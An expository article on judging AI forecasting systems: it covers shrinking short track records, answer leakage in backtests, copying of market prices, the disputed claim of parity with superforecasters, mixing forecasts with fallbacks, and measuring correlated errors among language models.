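Suppose a newly released forecaster has beaten the base rate by 0.05 on 12 strike questions, while similar forecasters beat it by 0.01 on average. Some of that 0.05 is probably luck. *Shrinkage* moves a short record toward the average of similar forecasters:

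estimate = w × own average + (1 − w) × group average, where w = n/(n + k) and k = σ²/τ²

Here σ is the standard deviation of the forecaster's results from question to question, and τ is the standard deviation of true skill among similar forecasters. If σ is 0.10 and τ is 0.02, k is 25.

| Questions | Weight on own record | Estimated improvement on base rate |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.32 | 0.023 |
| 25 | 0.50 | 0.030 |
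| 100 | 0.80 | 0.042 |
| 400 | 0.94 | 0.048 |

The agent can estimate τ from the group's results. If similar forecasters have 100 questions each and their averages have a variance of 0.0005, chance accounts for 0.10²/100 = 0.0001 of it. The remaining 0.0004 is variance in skill, so τ is √0.0004 = 0.02.

The agent should judge whether forecasters are similar by features it can check without looking at their scores, such as whether they share an underlying model or use the same kind of search tool. The estimate of a forecaster's accuracy is also a sensible starting point for weighting that forecaster when the agent combines several forecasts.

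Metaculus gets a similar effect by ranking bots on their total score instead of their average score. It scores each bot relative to the other entrants, so skipping a question adds zero to the total, the same as an average forecast. In spring 2026 the bot Preseen-Chestnut had the second-highest average score among the top ten but came fifth because it had answered fewer questions.

### Leaked answers

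In a *backtest*, a forecaster answers questions about past events while the tester tries to hide what happened. Developers like backtests because they take hours, whereas a live test can take months. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) nevertheless describes the live test as the ideal, because hiding the past from a language model is difficult.

A model tested on past questions can already have learned the answers in training. Karger and colleagues point out that developers only estimate the date at which a model's knowledge ends, and that later rounds of training may add newer facts. The model can also find the answers through search. Alur and colleagues give the example of a model that has to forecast, as of July 2024, whether Alphabet's stock will reach $190 by December. It searches for "Google stock price analysis" and finds an article stating that the stock reached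 that price. A date filter doesn't reliably prevent this, because websites update old articles and search providers often get the dates wrong.

An estimated 1.65% of the AIA system's search results leaked information from after the forecast date. Replacing the system's forecasts with 50% on every question with at least five suspicious results only worsened its Brier score from 0.1159 to 0.1166. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because the language model used to find leaks missed 9 of the 25 that people found in a sample of 502.

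Their live test rules out leakage. On 64 markets that closed in late August 2025, the system scored 0.1002 and the market price scored 0.1111, but 64 questions are far too few to show which forecasts better.

### Lucky winners, missing forecasts and changed models

The top-ranked forecaster among many is usually less accurate than its track record. If 527 equally good forecasters each had 100 independent results with a standard deviation of 0.10, the top one's average would be about 0.03 better than its true accuracy. Real entrants share questions and underlying models, which makes the effect smaller. An agent can avoid the problem by choosing a forecaster on one set of questions and measuring its accuracy on another. Metaculus picks its team of ten bots this way, using only questions that the professional forecasters don't answer.

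A track record can also look good because some forecasts are missing from it. A forecaster can raise its average by declining hard questions. ForecastBench requires entrants to answer every question, but some forecasts are still missing. Its original rule replaced a missing forecast on a market question with the crowd's forecast, so an entrant less accurate than the crowd would have gained by not answering. Dominus reports that entrants now need to answer 95% of the questions and that a missing forecast counts as 50%. In the Metaculus tournament, the software rejects numeric forecasts that put almost no probability inside the allowed range, so some of the bots' worst forecasts never count against them.

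Unresolved questions can distort a record as well. A question like "Will the union strike before December 31?" can resolve Yes in October, but it normally can't resolve No until the year ends. In October, the resolved questions of this kind will therefore include too many strikes, which makes a forecaster that leans toward "yes" look better than it is. The agent should count a question only once its deadline has passed, even if the answer came early.

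Finally, a track record under one name may come from several systems. Metaculus lets outside developers change their bots' models and prompts during a season, though it keeps its own bots fixed. An agent should log the version with every forecast and start a new record when the version changes. The agent can then use the old version's average in place of the group average in the shrinkage formula.

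### Copied market prices

A forecaster that repeats prediction market prices will have a good record on questions that have a market, but it will have no price to repeat when asked about a port strike that nobody trades on.

Alur and colleagues used 76 ForecastBench questions to measure how much a prediction-market price contributes to a model's forecasts. They blocked the major prediction-market sites, so the model saw a price only when they supplied it.

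| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.116 |
| Model given the price | 0.103 |
| Price alone | 0.096 |
| Model with search | 0.085 |
| Model with search, given the price | 0.075 |

When given the market price, the model improved its score from 0.116 to 0.103. Repeating the price unchanged would have scored 0.096, so the model's adjustments made the forecasts less accurate. The model with search beat the price without seeing it, which suggests that it found information the price didn't reflect. But if per-question score differences have a standard deviation of 0.10, 76 questions can reliably detect only gaps above about 0.03, so the order of neighboring rows could be due to chance.

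ForecastBench runs its own simple models on the same questions with and without the price. According to Dominus, their median score on the Brier Index (where always saying 50% scores 50) was 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9. An agent that judged these models by their score of 68.1 and then asked them about the port would get forecasts little better than always saying 50%.

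Some models copy the market prices they are given. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompt, and Bastani and colleagues found that it submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions. At the time, it ranked first among models on market questions, ahead of newer models.

Subtracting the market's score from each forecaster's score doesn't show who copied the market price. If everyone answers the same questions, every score changes by the same amount and the ranking stays the same. A better test is whether a forecast improves predictions that already use the price. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026) applied this test to 370,972 forecasts from 25 ForecastBench rounds. Adding a model's forecast to the price improved the average log score by about 0.001, which means about 0.1% more probability, in relative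 terms, on what happened. Adding human superforecasters' forecasts improved it by about 0.09, or 9%, although that figure comes from a single round.

Those results are mostly for models with simple prompts. The AIA system, which does its own research, improved on the market price when combined with it on the 1,610 market questions. The system alone scored 0.126, worse than the price at 0.111, but a mix with about a third of the weight on the system scored 0.106, better than either. Vaticinus Research, which develops forecasting systems, also found slightly better results for entrants that search, and suggests that research may matter more than model size.

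An agent needs a lot of data to run this test on a single forecaster, because the measure is too noisy to rank individual systems. The agent can more easily check how often the forecaster's probabilities are within half a percentage point of the market price, and how well the forecaster does on questions that have no market.

### Did 442 of 527 entrants lose to the price they saw?

*The Copier Line* reports that, as of August 11, 2026, 442 of 527 ForecastBench entrants had scored worse than the market price they were given, and none had demonstrably beaten it. Dominus took every entrant with at least 50 resolved market questions, subtracted the market's Brier score from the entrant's on each question, and resampled the questions 2,000 times to get a confidence interval for the average difference. With 527 tests, some entrants would appear to differ from the market by chance, so Dominus applied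 a standard correction that limits the expected share of false findings to 5%.

The statistics are sound, but the count uses the wrong market price to support that headline. Entrants saw the price from ten days before their forecasts were due, while the scoring compares their forecasts with the price on the due date. On 3,175 questions where both prices are available, the older one had a Brier score of 0.0843 and the newer one 0.0767. An entrant that copied the older price exactly would therefore score 0.0076 worse than the market. With 3,000 questions and a standard deviation of 0.10, that difference is about four standard errors, so the 442 entrants counted as losing to the market could include one that exactly copied the price it saw.

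The post explains the two prices and gives a separate count of how entries compared with the one entrants saw in their prompt. By that count, 204 of the 273 entries on the public leaderboard (75%) did no better than copying that price. This is the fairer figure, though the post gives no significance test for it.

Before correction for multiple tests, two entries beat even the newer price: a system from Cassi AI, by 0.0220 (p = 0.004), and the superforecasters' median forecast, by 0.0173 (p = 0.017). Dominus argues that neither needs the correction, because other people had singled them out weeks earlier. That argument is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's human standard from the start, but less convincing for Cassi, which attracted attention because it already topped the same leaderboard.

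### The dispute over parity with superforecasters

Those two entries are also central to the debate over whether AI has caught up with the best human forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) based its July 2026 claim of parity on systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind. It also reported that Cassi's was the first AI system to rank above superforecasters on market questions. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 41% of the time. For the xAI and DeepMind systems, the figures were 14% to 16%.

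A result like this may just mean that the sample was too small to show a difference between the forecasters. Only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had resolved by August. Even if Cassi had answered the same 57 and the differences had a standard deviation of 0.10, the test would reliably detect only gaps above 0.037. Cassi's lead on market questions was 0.0047, and confirming a lead that small would take about 3,500 shared questions. FRI wrote that the results fit parity better than they fit an AI lead.

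The superforecasters made their forecasts once, in July 2024, and the current systems have answered only later questions. Because the two groups share no questions, the whole comparison depends on the difficulty adjustment. FRI acknowledges that this extrapolation becomes less reliable with time.

The published scores are also easy to misread. In April, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* put the superforecasters' lead on market questions at 80.3 to 75.8 on the Brier Index. By August the superforecasters had 75.6 and Cassi 76.6. The superforecasters' forecasts and their advantage over the market price hadn't changed. Their index fell because ForecastBench calculates it from that advantage plus the average difficulty of all its market questions, and the newer questions were harder. The Forecasting Research Institute's projections also depend on the scale. Its *Making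 Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* explains that the projected date for parity moved from March to May 2027 when the institute switched from Brier scores to the index.

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objected to the July claim on several grounds:

- **An old baseline.** The AI systems keep improving, but the human forecasts they have to match are two years old.
- **People working alone.** The superforecasters worked mostly by themselves and updated little, although research shows that teams do better.
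- **Easy questions.** Some "market questions", such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, are closer to looking up data than to judging a new situation.
- **Copying.** FRI's post didn't address whether the top systems forecast independently or only combine market prices.

The superforecasters also saw market prices, which weakens the copying objection as an argument against parity. One wrote that a price of 36% seemed "about right". Cassi also did better than the newer price, which was not in its prompt. But its system retrieves current information, so it may have found later prices, and nobody outside the company can tell how much of its accuracy comes from those prices.

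Good Judgment also cites a *Financial Times* test on Federal Reserve rate decisions, in which an AI system only matched the market and relied heavily on market-based trackers. The test began in November 2024, and the Fed makes about eight rate decisions a year, so the test covers too few of them to be good evidence of overall accuracy.

The objections about old forecasts and solitary work don't apply to the Metaculus tournaments, where professionals and bots answer the same new questions and the professionals can see and discuss each other's forecasts. The near-tie in summer 2026 that Wilson reported is therefore better evidence for parity than ForecastBench, though only for a team of ten bots on short-term questions. Good Judgment wrote in July that the professionals had led every tournament "by a large margin", which was true of most earlier ones but not of spring 2026.

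FRI announced a new round of superforecaster predictions for fall 2026 but had published no results from it by early December. On November 19, Alexander wrote that AI now equals or beats top humans, still citing the July post. If people and AI systems answer the same questions at the same time in the new round, with equal access to market prices, about 200 independent questions would be enough to detect a gap of 0.02. Confirming a lead as small as Cassi's would still require thousands of questions.

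## Allowing for doubt about the forecaster on this question

The three corrected forecasts for the port are 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60. Their average is 0.70, well above the threshold for rerouting. But the corrections are based on past disputes, and this one may be different. Suppose local newspapers covered the earlier talks every day, but the union and the port operator have agreed to keep these secret. The forecasters may be much less accurate without that coverage.

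This doubt is model uncertainty. An agent can remove it by learning more about the forecaster, but the chance of a strike may still be 50%, because the talks really could go either way.

### Mixing the forecast with a fallback

A simple way to allow for model uncertainty is to mix the forecast with a fallback:

p = r × forecast + (1 − r) × fallback

Here r is the probability that the forecaster's record applies to this question, and the fallback is the probability the agent would use without the forecast. For the port, the fallback is the 20% base rate. If the agent thinks the record is as likely to apply as not, r is 0.5 and the result is 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.45. Leaving the shipment alone then costs 27,000 on average, compared with 30,000 for rerouting, so the decision reverses. The agent should reroute only if r is above 0.6.

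The rule also limits extreme forecasts. With r = 0.95 and a fallback of 0.20, the result always stays between 0.01 and 0.96. Many developers of forecasting bots do this more crudely by capping their bots' probabilities. *AI Forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus's own analyses and other research, reports that 38% of the prize-winning bots in a fall 2025 survey used caps, and that these bots tended to score higher than the other winners. This is probably because a bot that misreads one article and forecasts with near certainty can lose a season's gains.

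The agent should lower r only for reasons to think this question differs from those in the record. It has already cut A's forecast from 0.90 to 0.80 because A was overconfident in the past, so lowering r for the same overconfidence would count it twice.

### When the doubt matters and when it doesn't

For a single decision about one shipment, only the average probability matters. Leaving the shipment alone costs 42,000 on average if the record applies and 12,000 if it doesn't. The average of those is 27,000, which is also the expected cost when a thoroughly tested forecaster gives a probability of 0.45.

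The two cases differ once the agent can learn about the forecasters. Suppose the forecasters also give an average of 0.70 for a second port with secret talks, and their record applies to both ports or to neither. If the first port has a strike, r rises from 0.50 to 0.78 (0.5 × 0.70/0.45), and the probability for the second port rises from 0.45 to 0.59, enough to justify rerouting. If the first port settles, r falls to 0.27 and the probability for the second port falls to 0.34. An agent that based its 0.45 on hundreds of similar disputes would hardly change its probability in either case.

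Evidence that bears on the strike but not on the forecasters' reliability changes both agents' probabilities equally. For example, a report that is twice as likely before a strike as before a settlement raises each agent's probability of a strike from 0.45 to 0.62.

Doubt also gives the agent a reason to investigate whether the record applies. The answer would change 0.45 to either 0.70 or 0.20, which are on opposite sides of the threshold, so finding it may be worth the effort.

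Doubt about the forecaster increases the risk when many decisions rest on its forecasts. Suppose a company has 100 shipments going through 100 ports, each with a forecast of 0.70 and a fallback of 0.20. Rerouting none of them costs 2.7 million on average. If the 0.45 probability of a strike at each port is well established and the strikes are independent, the total will almost always be between 2.1 and 3.3 million. But if there are equal chances that the forecaster's record applies to all the ports or to none, the total will be around 4.2 million or around 1.2 million. Rerouting them all costs 3 million, which is more than the average cost of rerouting none, but a company that couldn't survive a loss of 4.2 million might prefer it.

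### Spread across repeated runs

To choose r, an agent can start by asking a forecaster the same question several times. Alur and colleagues found that averaging ten runs of the AIA system improved its Brier score on the 498 ForecastBench questions from 0.1182 to 0.1140.

These two scores also show roughly how much the runs varied. The expected Brier score of an average of R runs is c + σ²/R, where σ² is the variance between runs and c is the score that unlimited runs would reach. Solving for σ and c gives about 7 percentage points and 0.1135. Unlimited runs would therefore remove only about 4% of the single-run score, and five runs would achieve four fifths of that reduction. The rest of the score comes from chance in the events and from mistakes that the runs share. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) uses a similar formula for coding tests, where repetition also removes only the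 variation within each problem.

A more recent system gave more consistent forecasts. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) ran it five times on each of 50 Polymarket questions, and the standard deviation of its forecasts averaged about 4 percentage points with both GPT-5.4 and its smaller version. The standard deviation was below 10 points on at least 94% of the questions, so the 20-point spread that Murphy saw on one tournament question would be unusual for this system.

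A wide spread across runs of B is a useful warning. Alur and colleagues attribute unstable runs partly to chance but also to missed information and wrong base rates, so the agent should compare what the runs found. A narrow spread is much less informative, because the runs can agree and still be wrong. If five runs all read the same outdated article about the union's demands, they will probably agree.

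*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) measured this effect in a related field by testing two statistical methods for estimating how often a language model produces a very rare output. The methods made large errors on some outputs and repeated them almost exactly on each run. Variation between runs made up at most 1.2% of the variance in the errors.

A language model's repeated forecasts can agree closely and still be wrong. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) collected three forecasts from a language model for each of 6,075 survey responses and found that about 96% of the variance was between responses, so repeated forecasts for the same response differed little. That percentage could be just as high if all three forecasts for a response were wrong by the same amount.

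### Disagreement among forecasters

Disagreement among AI advisers is a better sign of a hard question than of an unreliable forecaster. In *When AI Advisors Agree*, Ramdowar (2026) studied 928 forecasts of quarterly asset returns from iPulse AI, the investment platform where he works. Each forecast was the average of forecasts from seven AI advisers, all built on Gemini models. He sorted the averaged forecasts into four equal groups by how much the advisers disagreed, and compared their errors with those from predicting no price change.

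| Average error, percentage points | Least disagreement | Most disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Seven advisers | 10.31 | 21.05 |
| Predicting no change | 9.89 | 21.15 |

The advisers' errors doubled as their disagreement rose, but so did the errors of a method that ignored the advisers. The advisers disagreed more about volatile assets, which are harder for anyone to predict. Even where they agreed most, their forecasts were no more accurate than predicting no change.

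The study covers only four overlapping quarters on one platform, and returns are not yes-or-no events. It is still a good reason not to raise r just because A, B and C are close together, especially since forecasters can also agree because of a shared error. If the three had given 0.95, 0.80 and 0.35, the average would still be 0.70, but the agent should look for whatever one of them had found and the others had missed.

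### Missing or stale information

A forecaster's record applies only if the forecaster can still get the kind of information it had when it earned that record. In a live test on 64 markets, Alur and colleagues found that removing search from the AIA system worsened its Brier score from 0.1002 to 0.3609, which is much worse than always forecasting 50%. The sample is small, but the difference is too large to plausibly be due to chance.

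On ForecastBench, removing search worsened the score far less, from 0.1140 to 0.1230. The age of the model's knowledge probably explains much of the difference. OpenAI's o3, for example, has a reported knowledge cutoff of May 2024, two months before the ForecastBench questions but more than 14 months before the live test. The 64 markets were also the ones that closed within days, when recent news matters most. On 1,750 markets that were still open, removing search raised the average squared distance from the market price less sharply, from 0.052 to 0.091.

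A score of 0.3609 means that the system was often confidently wrong. It didn't default to 50% when it lacked information, so an agent can't reliably tell from the stated probability that a search failed. The agent has to check the search log or ask for sources and dates. *AI Forecasting in 2026* describes a related failure, in which bots mistake an open question for a resolved one and submit a near-certain forecast.

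Finding the right article matters as much as having a search tool. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* reports that a small forecasting model, EF-8B, was right 86% to 94% of the time when the news in its prompt mentioned the correct answer and 26% to 33% when it didn't. Part of that gap may be because easier questions get more informative coverage.

More news can also mislead a model. In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, Karkar and Chopra (2025) gave four older models 150 questions, with and without ten news snippets per question. The snippets raised GPT-5's overall accuracy by about 3 percentage points and lowered the other three models' accuracy by 2 to 4, but all of these differences could be due to chance. The individual failures are more informative. One model correctly answered that US tariffs on China wouldn't exceed 150% by the end of June, then changed its answer after reading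 headlines that such a rise was likely. A union's strike threats similarly produce headlines that a strike is likely, but most of the deadlines in the port example passed without one.

### Question type and time to resolution

Without news, GPT-5 was right on 84% of Karkar and Chopra's geopolitics questions but on only 52% of their sports questions. There were 25 questions of each type, and the geopolitics questions may simply have been easier. (Accuracy is safer to use here than their Brier scores. GPT-4.1's 0.40 on geopolitics is impossibly high for a model that was right 88% of the time, unless the scoring sometimes treated confidence in "no" as the probability of "yes".)

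Similarly, a short time to resolution doesn't justify a high r if the fallback is a market price. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that models forecast more accurately as an event approached, but market prices improved faster because traders reacted sooner to breaking news. Some models beat the market at longer horizons and fell behind it close to resolution. The agent should also ask for a new forecast if important news has come out since the last one.

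Evidence is mixed on whether forecasting skill carries over to different kinds of questions. AI systems matched superforecasters on ForecastBench's data-series questions in May 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, and one first ranked above them on its market questions in July. Market questions include more one-off events, and skill on them seems to have followed fairly quickly. But Good Judgment points out that the questions resolved so far are mostly short-range.

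AI forecasters have almost no track record on long-range questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) asked four leading models for the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe killing at least 10% of the world's population by 2050. Claude Opus 5 gave 1.5% and GPT-6 Astra gave 7.5%, about a fivefold difference in odds. The median of the four was 6%, while human experts asked a similar question had given 2%. An agent can't tell which of these forecasts is best from good scores on questions that resolve within months.

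AI systems also remain weak at conditional questions. The researchers Alexander spoke to expected them to improve gradually, rather than suddenly once a model understands the idea. In November 2026, the researchers still thought AI systems were worse than top superforecasters at these questions, and better measurements were months away.

*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) tested how well models could predict, from the early results of an AI run, how much further its score would rise. The baseline forecast was that the score would stay at its latest value. The models beat this baseline on some sources of runs and did clearly worse on others, and none beat it across all of them. Giving GPT-5.6 Sol the full context of a run raised its error by 27% compared with showing it only the score curve, while Claude Opus 5 showed no clear change. An agent that had seen only the sources on which the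 models did well would have set r much too high for the others.

Human forecasters call for the same caution, since their accuracy can vary by subject. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, notes that the technical predictions in the scenario *What 2026 Looks Like* mostly held up, while those about politics and culture mostly didn't. This is only one scenario, but its accuracy on AI capabilities would have been a poor guide to its accuracy on politics.

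### Estimating r

If the agent has resolved questions of the doubtful kind, it can estimate r from them. For each one, let f be the corrected forecast, g the fallback and y the outcome, 1 or 0. The weight that would have given the best Brier score is

r = Σ(f − g)(y − g) / Σ(f − g)²

*When Do Language Models Add Value?* derives this formula for mixing a language model's forecast with an outside one. The formula measures how often moving from the fallback toward the forecast also meant moving toward the outcome. If the forecasts averaged 0.70 in each of 20 past disputes with secret talks, and 9 ended in strikes, the formula gives (0.45 − 0.20)/(0.70 − 0.20) = 0.5.

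Twenty disputes are far too few to estimate r precisely. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.06 to 0.94, which includes values that would justify either decision. The agent should therefore shrink the estimate toward one from a broader group, such as all disputes with little news coverage.

The fitted weight also depends on the fallback. When Alur and colleagues mixed the AIA system's forecasts with market prices, the best weight on the system was 0.87 on one set of questions and 0.33 on another, where the market was more accurate. The second weight was low because the price already contained much of the information in the system's forecasts, not because the system's record applied only a third of the time. Similarly, in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, the average total weight on the models was 0.20 for the markets and forecasting crowds with the least participation and 0.03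 for those with the most. A weight fitted against market prices would be too low for the port, where the fallback is only a base rate.

With fewer than 150 resolved questions, the system in that study ignores the language models and returns the outside forecast. That rule is reasonable when the outside forecast is a market price, but too strict when it's a base rate that includes no information about the current dispute.

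The agent shouldn't set r from the forecaster's stated confidence. In the same study, stated confidence was no better than chance at predicting when a model would beat the outside forecast, with an AUROC between 0.463 and 0.501. The model's past results against the outside forecast were a better predictor and reached an AUROC of 0.681.

If the record comes from backtests, the agent should also ask whether the forecaster recognized the events. *SocietyBench* (2026) offers one way to test this by replacing all the names and shifting all the dates before asking a model what happens next. A forecaster that does well only when it sees the real names may be remembering the answers.

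### When moving toward a base rate is wrong

The fallback should include everything relevant that the agent knows apart from the forecast. Suppose the agent confirms that the union's members have voted to strike, and that after such votes in the past, half of the deadlines were followed by strikes. The fallback is then 0.50, and with r still at 0.5 the result is 0.60, so the agent should reroute. It shouldn't mix the forecast with 20%, because it already knows that number is out of date.

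A forecaster may also have used the base rate already. In the Metaculus survey, 40% of the top 15 bots calculated base rates rigorously, compared with 7% of the lower half of winners. If such a forecaster has been well calibrated on similar disputes and nothing has changed, r should be close to 1, because pulling its forecast toward 20% would make it too cautious.

Moving toward a base rate raises low forecasts as well as lowering high ones, so it isn't always the cautious choice. With r = 0.5 and a fallback of 0.20, a forecast of 0.02 becomes 0.11. If the forecaster gave 0.02 because it had found a ratified contract, the agent should check the contract before raising the forecast.

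Base rates are least useful when the world is changing quickly. Alexander reports that in summer 2026 top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous math problems, that year. AI solved one by the end of November. Mixing the 5% with a historical rate of zero would have made the forecast worse. Yet in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, models predicted further gains when a run's scores had stopped rising, and those gains didn't happen. Both cases concern AI progress, but an agent should have adjusted the forecast away from the historical pattern in the first case and toward it in the second.

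## Measuring whether forecasters make the same errors

After correction, A, B and C all still put the chance of a strike above 50%. Their agreement is a much weaker reason to reroute if all three relied on the same false report. Forecasters have *correlated errors* when they tend to be wrong on the same questions and in the same direction, and this happens even with models from different companies.

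### Why different models fail together

Companies train their models on much of the same public text, so the models can pick up the same false facts and habits of judgment. Spiro tested three older models that leaned toward "yes" and checked whether people did too. On questions resolved before ChatGPT's release, the models and Metaculus's human forecasters tended to overestimate probabilities on the same topics, with a correlation of 0.87. This is weak evidence for a common source, because it rests on only five topics (p = 0.053) and the correlation was −0.28 on later questions.

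After this first stage, companies train their models further in similar ways, for example by rewarding answers that people rate highly. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, and that the trend is stronger in models trained to follow instructions. This fits the idea that later training makes models more alike, but doesn't prove it.

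Two products can also be nearly the same model under different names. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared Google's text-unicorn with Writer's Palmyra X v3. Both were wrong on about 22% of the test questions, and on those questions they chose the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time. The researchers knew of no public statement connecting the two models. An agent that consulted both would have learned almost nothing from the second. Other forecasters openly share a model, such as Ramdowar's seven advisers, which all used Gemini.

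Finally, forecasters may read the same search results. In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, Kota (2026) gave identical documents to three models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta and had them decide how 1,189 questions from the prediction market Kalshi had turned out, which is easier than forecasting them. The correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.53 to 0.69. Meta's model was wrong on 19% of all questions, but on 77% of those that DeepSeek's model got wrong.

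Kota didn't test the models with separate searches, so the study can't show how much of this came from the shared documents. Models also make correlated errors without any documents. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, asked 15 small and medium-sized models to estimate quantities from memory and found that different models' errors correlated at 0.59. They couldn't identify the cause. Errors in the answer key would also make the models' errors correlate, but removing the suspicious questions changed the shared error by only about 5%.

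### How often models make the same mistake

Kim and colleagues made the largest comparison, using the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from one leaderboard and of 349 models to 12,032 questions from another. For each pair of models, they took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer.

| | 71 models | 349 models |
|---|---|---|
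| Same wrong answer, average pair | 60% | 42% |
| Expected from random choice among wrong answers | 33% | 13% |

Random choice is too low a baseline, because test writers include plausible wrong answers that people would often choose too. The differences between pairs are more informative. On the first leaderboard, a typical pair of models from different companies gave the same wrong answer to 60% of the questions they both got wrong. The fitted figure rises to 74% if both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average, while coming from the same company adds only 2 percentage points. On the second leaderboard, sharing a company or a base architecture added 7 to 8 points, more than the 5 points from higher accuracy. Choosing models from different companies therefore helps, but the errors of accurate models still aren't independent.

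Goel and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a measure that adjusts for accuracy. Two models that are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions will agree on 82% of them by chance (both right on 81% and both wrong on 1%). Their measure, called CAPA, is

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two models actually agree on 91% of questions, CAPA is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. It also uses the models' probabilities, so answers of 49% and 51% count as nearly the same. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in the same group from other developers. More accurate models were more similar to each other. Hard questions don't seem to explain this, because models were only slightly more similar on them.

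### The effective number of forecasters

The *effective number of forecasters* is how many independent forecasters would carry as much information as the correlated ones at hand. Suppose the errors of n forecasters all have variance σ², and each pair has correlation ρ. The variance of their average error is the sum of n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, divided by n²:

(nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²) / n² = σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

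With m independent forecasters it would be σ²/m. The two are equal when

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

This is the same discount that applies to related questions in a track record. As n grows, m approaches 1/ρ and never exceeds it.

| Correlation | 3 forecasters | 10 forecasters | No limit on number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 10.0 | unlimited |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

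If the errors of A, B and C have a correlation of 0.5, the three forecasters carry as much information as 1.5 independent ones, and adding seven more like them would raise this number by only 0.3. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, called the upper limits on this number "remarkably low". According to *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, they calculated how many independent experts would leave a decision maker with the same uncertainty as a group of correlated experts.

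A few language models can be enough to come close to the ceiling. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer to each. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent models. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise that number above 2.6. Groups of five of the models were equivalent to 2.0 on average, so the last four added only 0.2.

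Running one model many times adds even less. In the study by Fortuna and Bertalanič, repeated answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.91, so thirty of them were equivalent to 1.1 independent answers. Averaging thirty answers reduced the error by a median of 1.7%. If the answers had been independent and right on average for each question, averaging them would have reduced the error by at least 74%.

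The formula assumes that all forecasters are equally accurate and count equally in the average. The pairs can then have different correlations, and ρ is their average. An agent that gives forecasters different weights needs the correlation for each pair.

### Three models on 568 questions

Those studies used test questions with known answers. Spiro measured how correlated the models' errors were on actual forecasting questions, using the same three models and 568 Metaculus questions as in the finding of a lean toward "yes". A model's error on each question was its forecast minus the outcome, so a forecast of 0.70 had an error of −0.30 if the event happened and +0.70 if it didn't.

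GPT-4o's and Claude's errors had a correlation of 0.82, and each model's errors had a correlation of about 0.75 with Gemini's. The average across the three pairs was 0.77. It was 0.78 after excluding questions whose answers the models may have seen in training, so leaked answers don't explain the result.

With three forecasters and ρ = 0.77, the formula gives 3/(1 + 2 × 0.77), or about 1.2 effective forecasters. Spiro reports 1.3, which is the limit (1/0.77) for an unlimited number of models. Spiro's conclusion that consulting all three is only slightly better than consulting one seems to follow from either number.

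A correlation also doesn't reflect the models' shared lean toward "yes", because it measures only how errors vary around their averages. Averaging the forecasts doesn't remove the lean either, so the agent has to correct each forecast before averaging.

### The outcome's own chance

A bigger problem is that forecast minus outcome includes luck. If strikes follow 20% of deadlines and a strike happens, everyone who forecast 20% has an error of −0.80, though nobody made a mistake. Two perfect forecasters would have identical errors on every question, so their errors would have a correlation of 1 even though neither made any mistakes.

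The error has two parts:

forecast − outcome = (forecast − true chance) + (true chance − outcome)

The gap between a forecast and the outcome combines the forecaster's mistake about the true probability with the randomness of the outcome, which is the same for all forecasters. Suppose the true chance of a strike is 20% at every deadline, and two forecasters miss it by independent errors with a standard deviation of 10 points. Each forecaster's mistakes have a variance of 0.01, while the outcome has a variance of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The measured correlation between their gaps is then 0.16/0.17, or 0.94. An agent that treated 0.94 as the correlation between their mistakes would conclude that the second forecaster was almost useless, even though averaging the two forecasts would halve the variance of the mistakes.

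Spiro doesn't separate the two parts, but the published scores allow a rough estimate. The three models had an average Brier score of 0.175, or 0.162 after subtracting the part due to their constant leans. A correlation of 0.77 means that about 0.125 of this was common to a typical pair. Metaculus's human crowd had a Brier score of 0.084 on the same questions. Even a perfect forecaster's score includes the outcome's chance, so 0.084 is a rough upper bound on it. Subtracting this from both figures gives

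(0.125 − 0.084) / (0.162 − 0.084) ≈ 0.5

This figure is a rough calculation that doesn't appear in Spiro's paper. It would make the three models equivalent to about 1.5 independent forecasters. If the outcomes involved less chance than 0.084, the correlation would be higher. The same calculation without the possibly leaked questions gives a correlation of about 0.6.

The bound is also rough because the crowd could follow the news, while the models had only the question and its background text. Some of the remaining correlation may therefore come from news that all three models lacked. This correlation still matters to an agent, because a fourth model without the news would make the same errors, but giving the models a search tool might reduce it.

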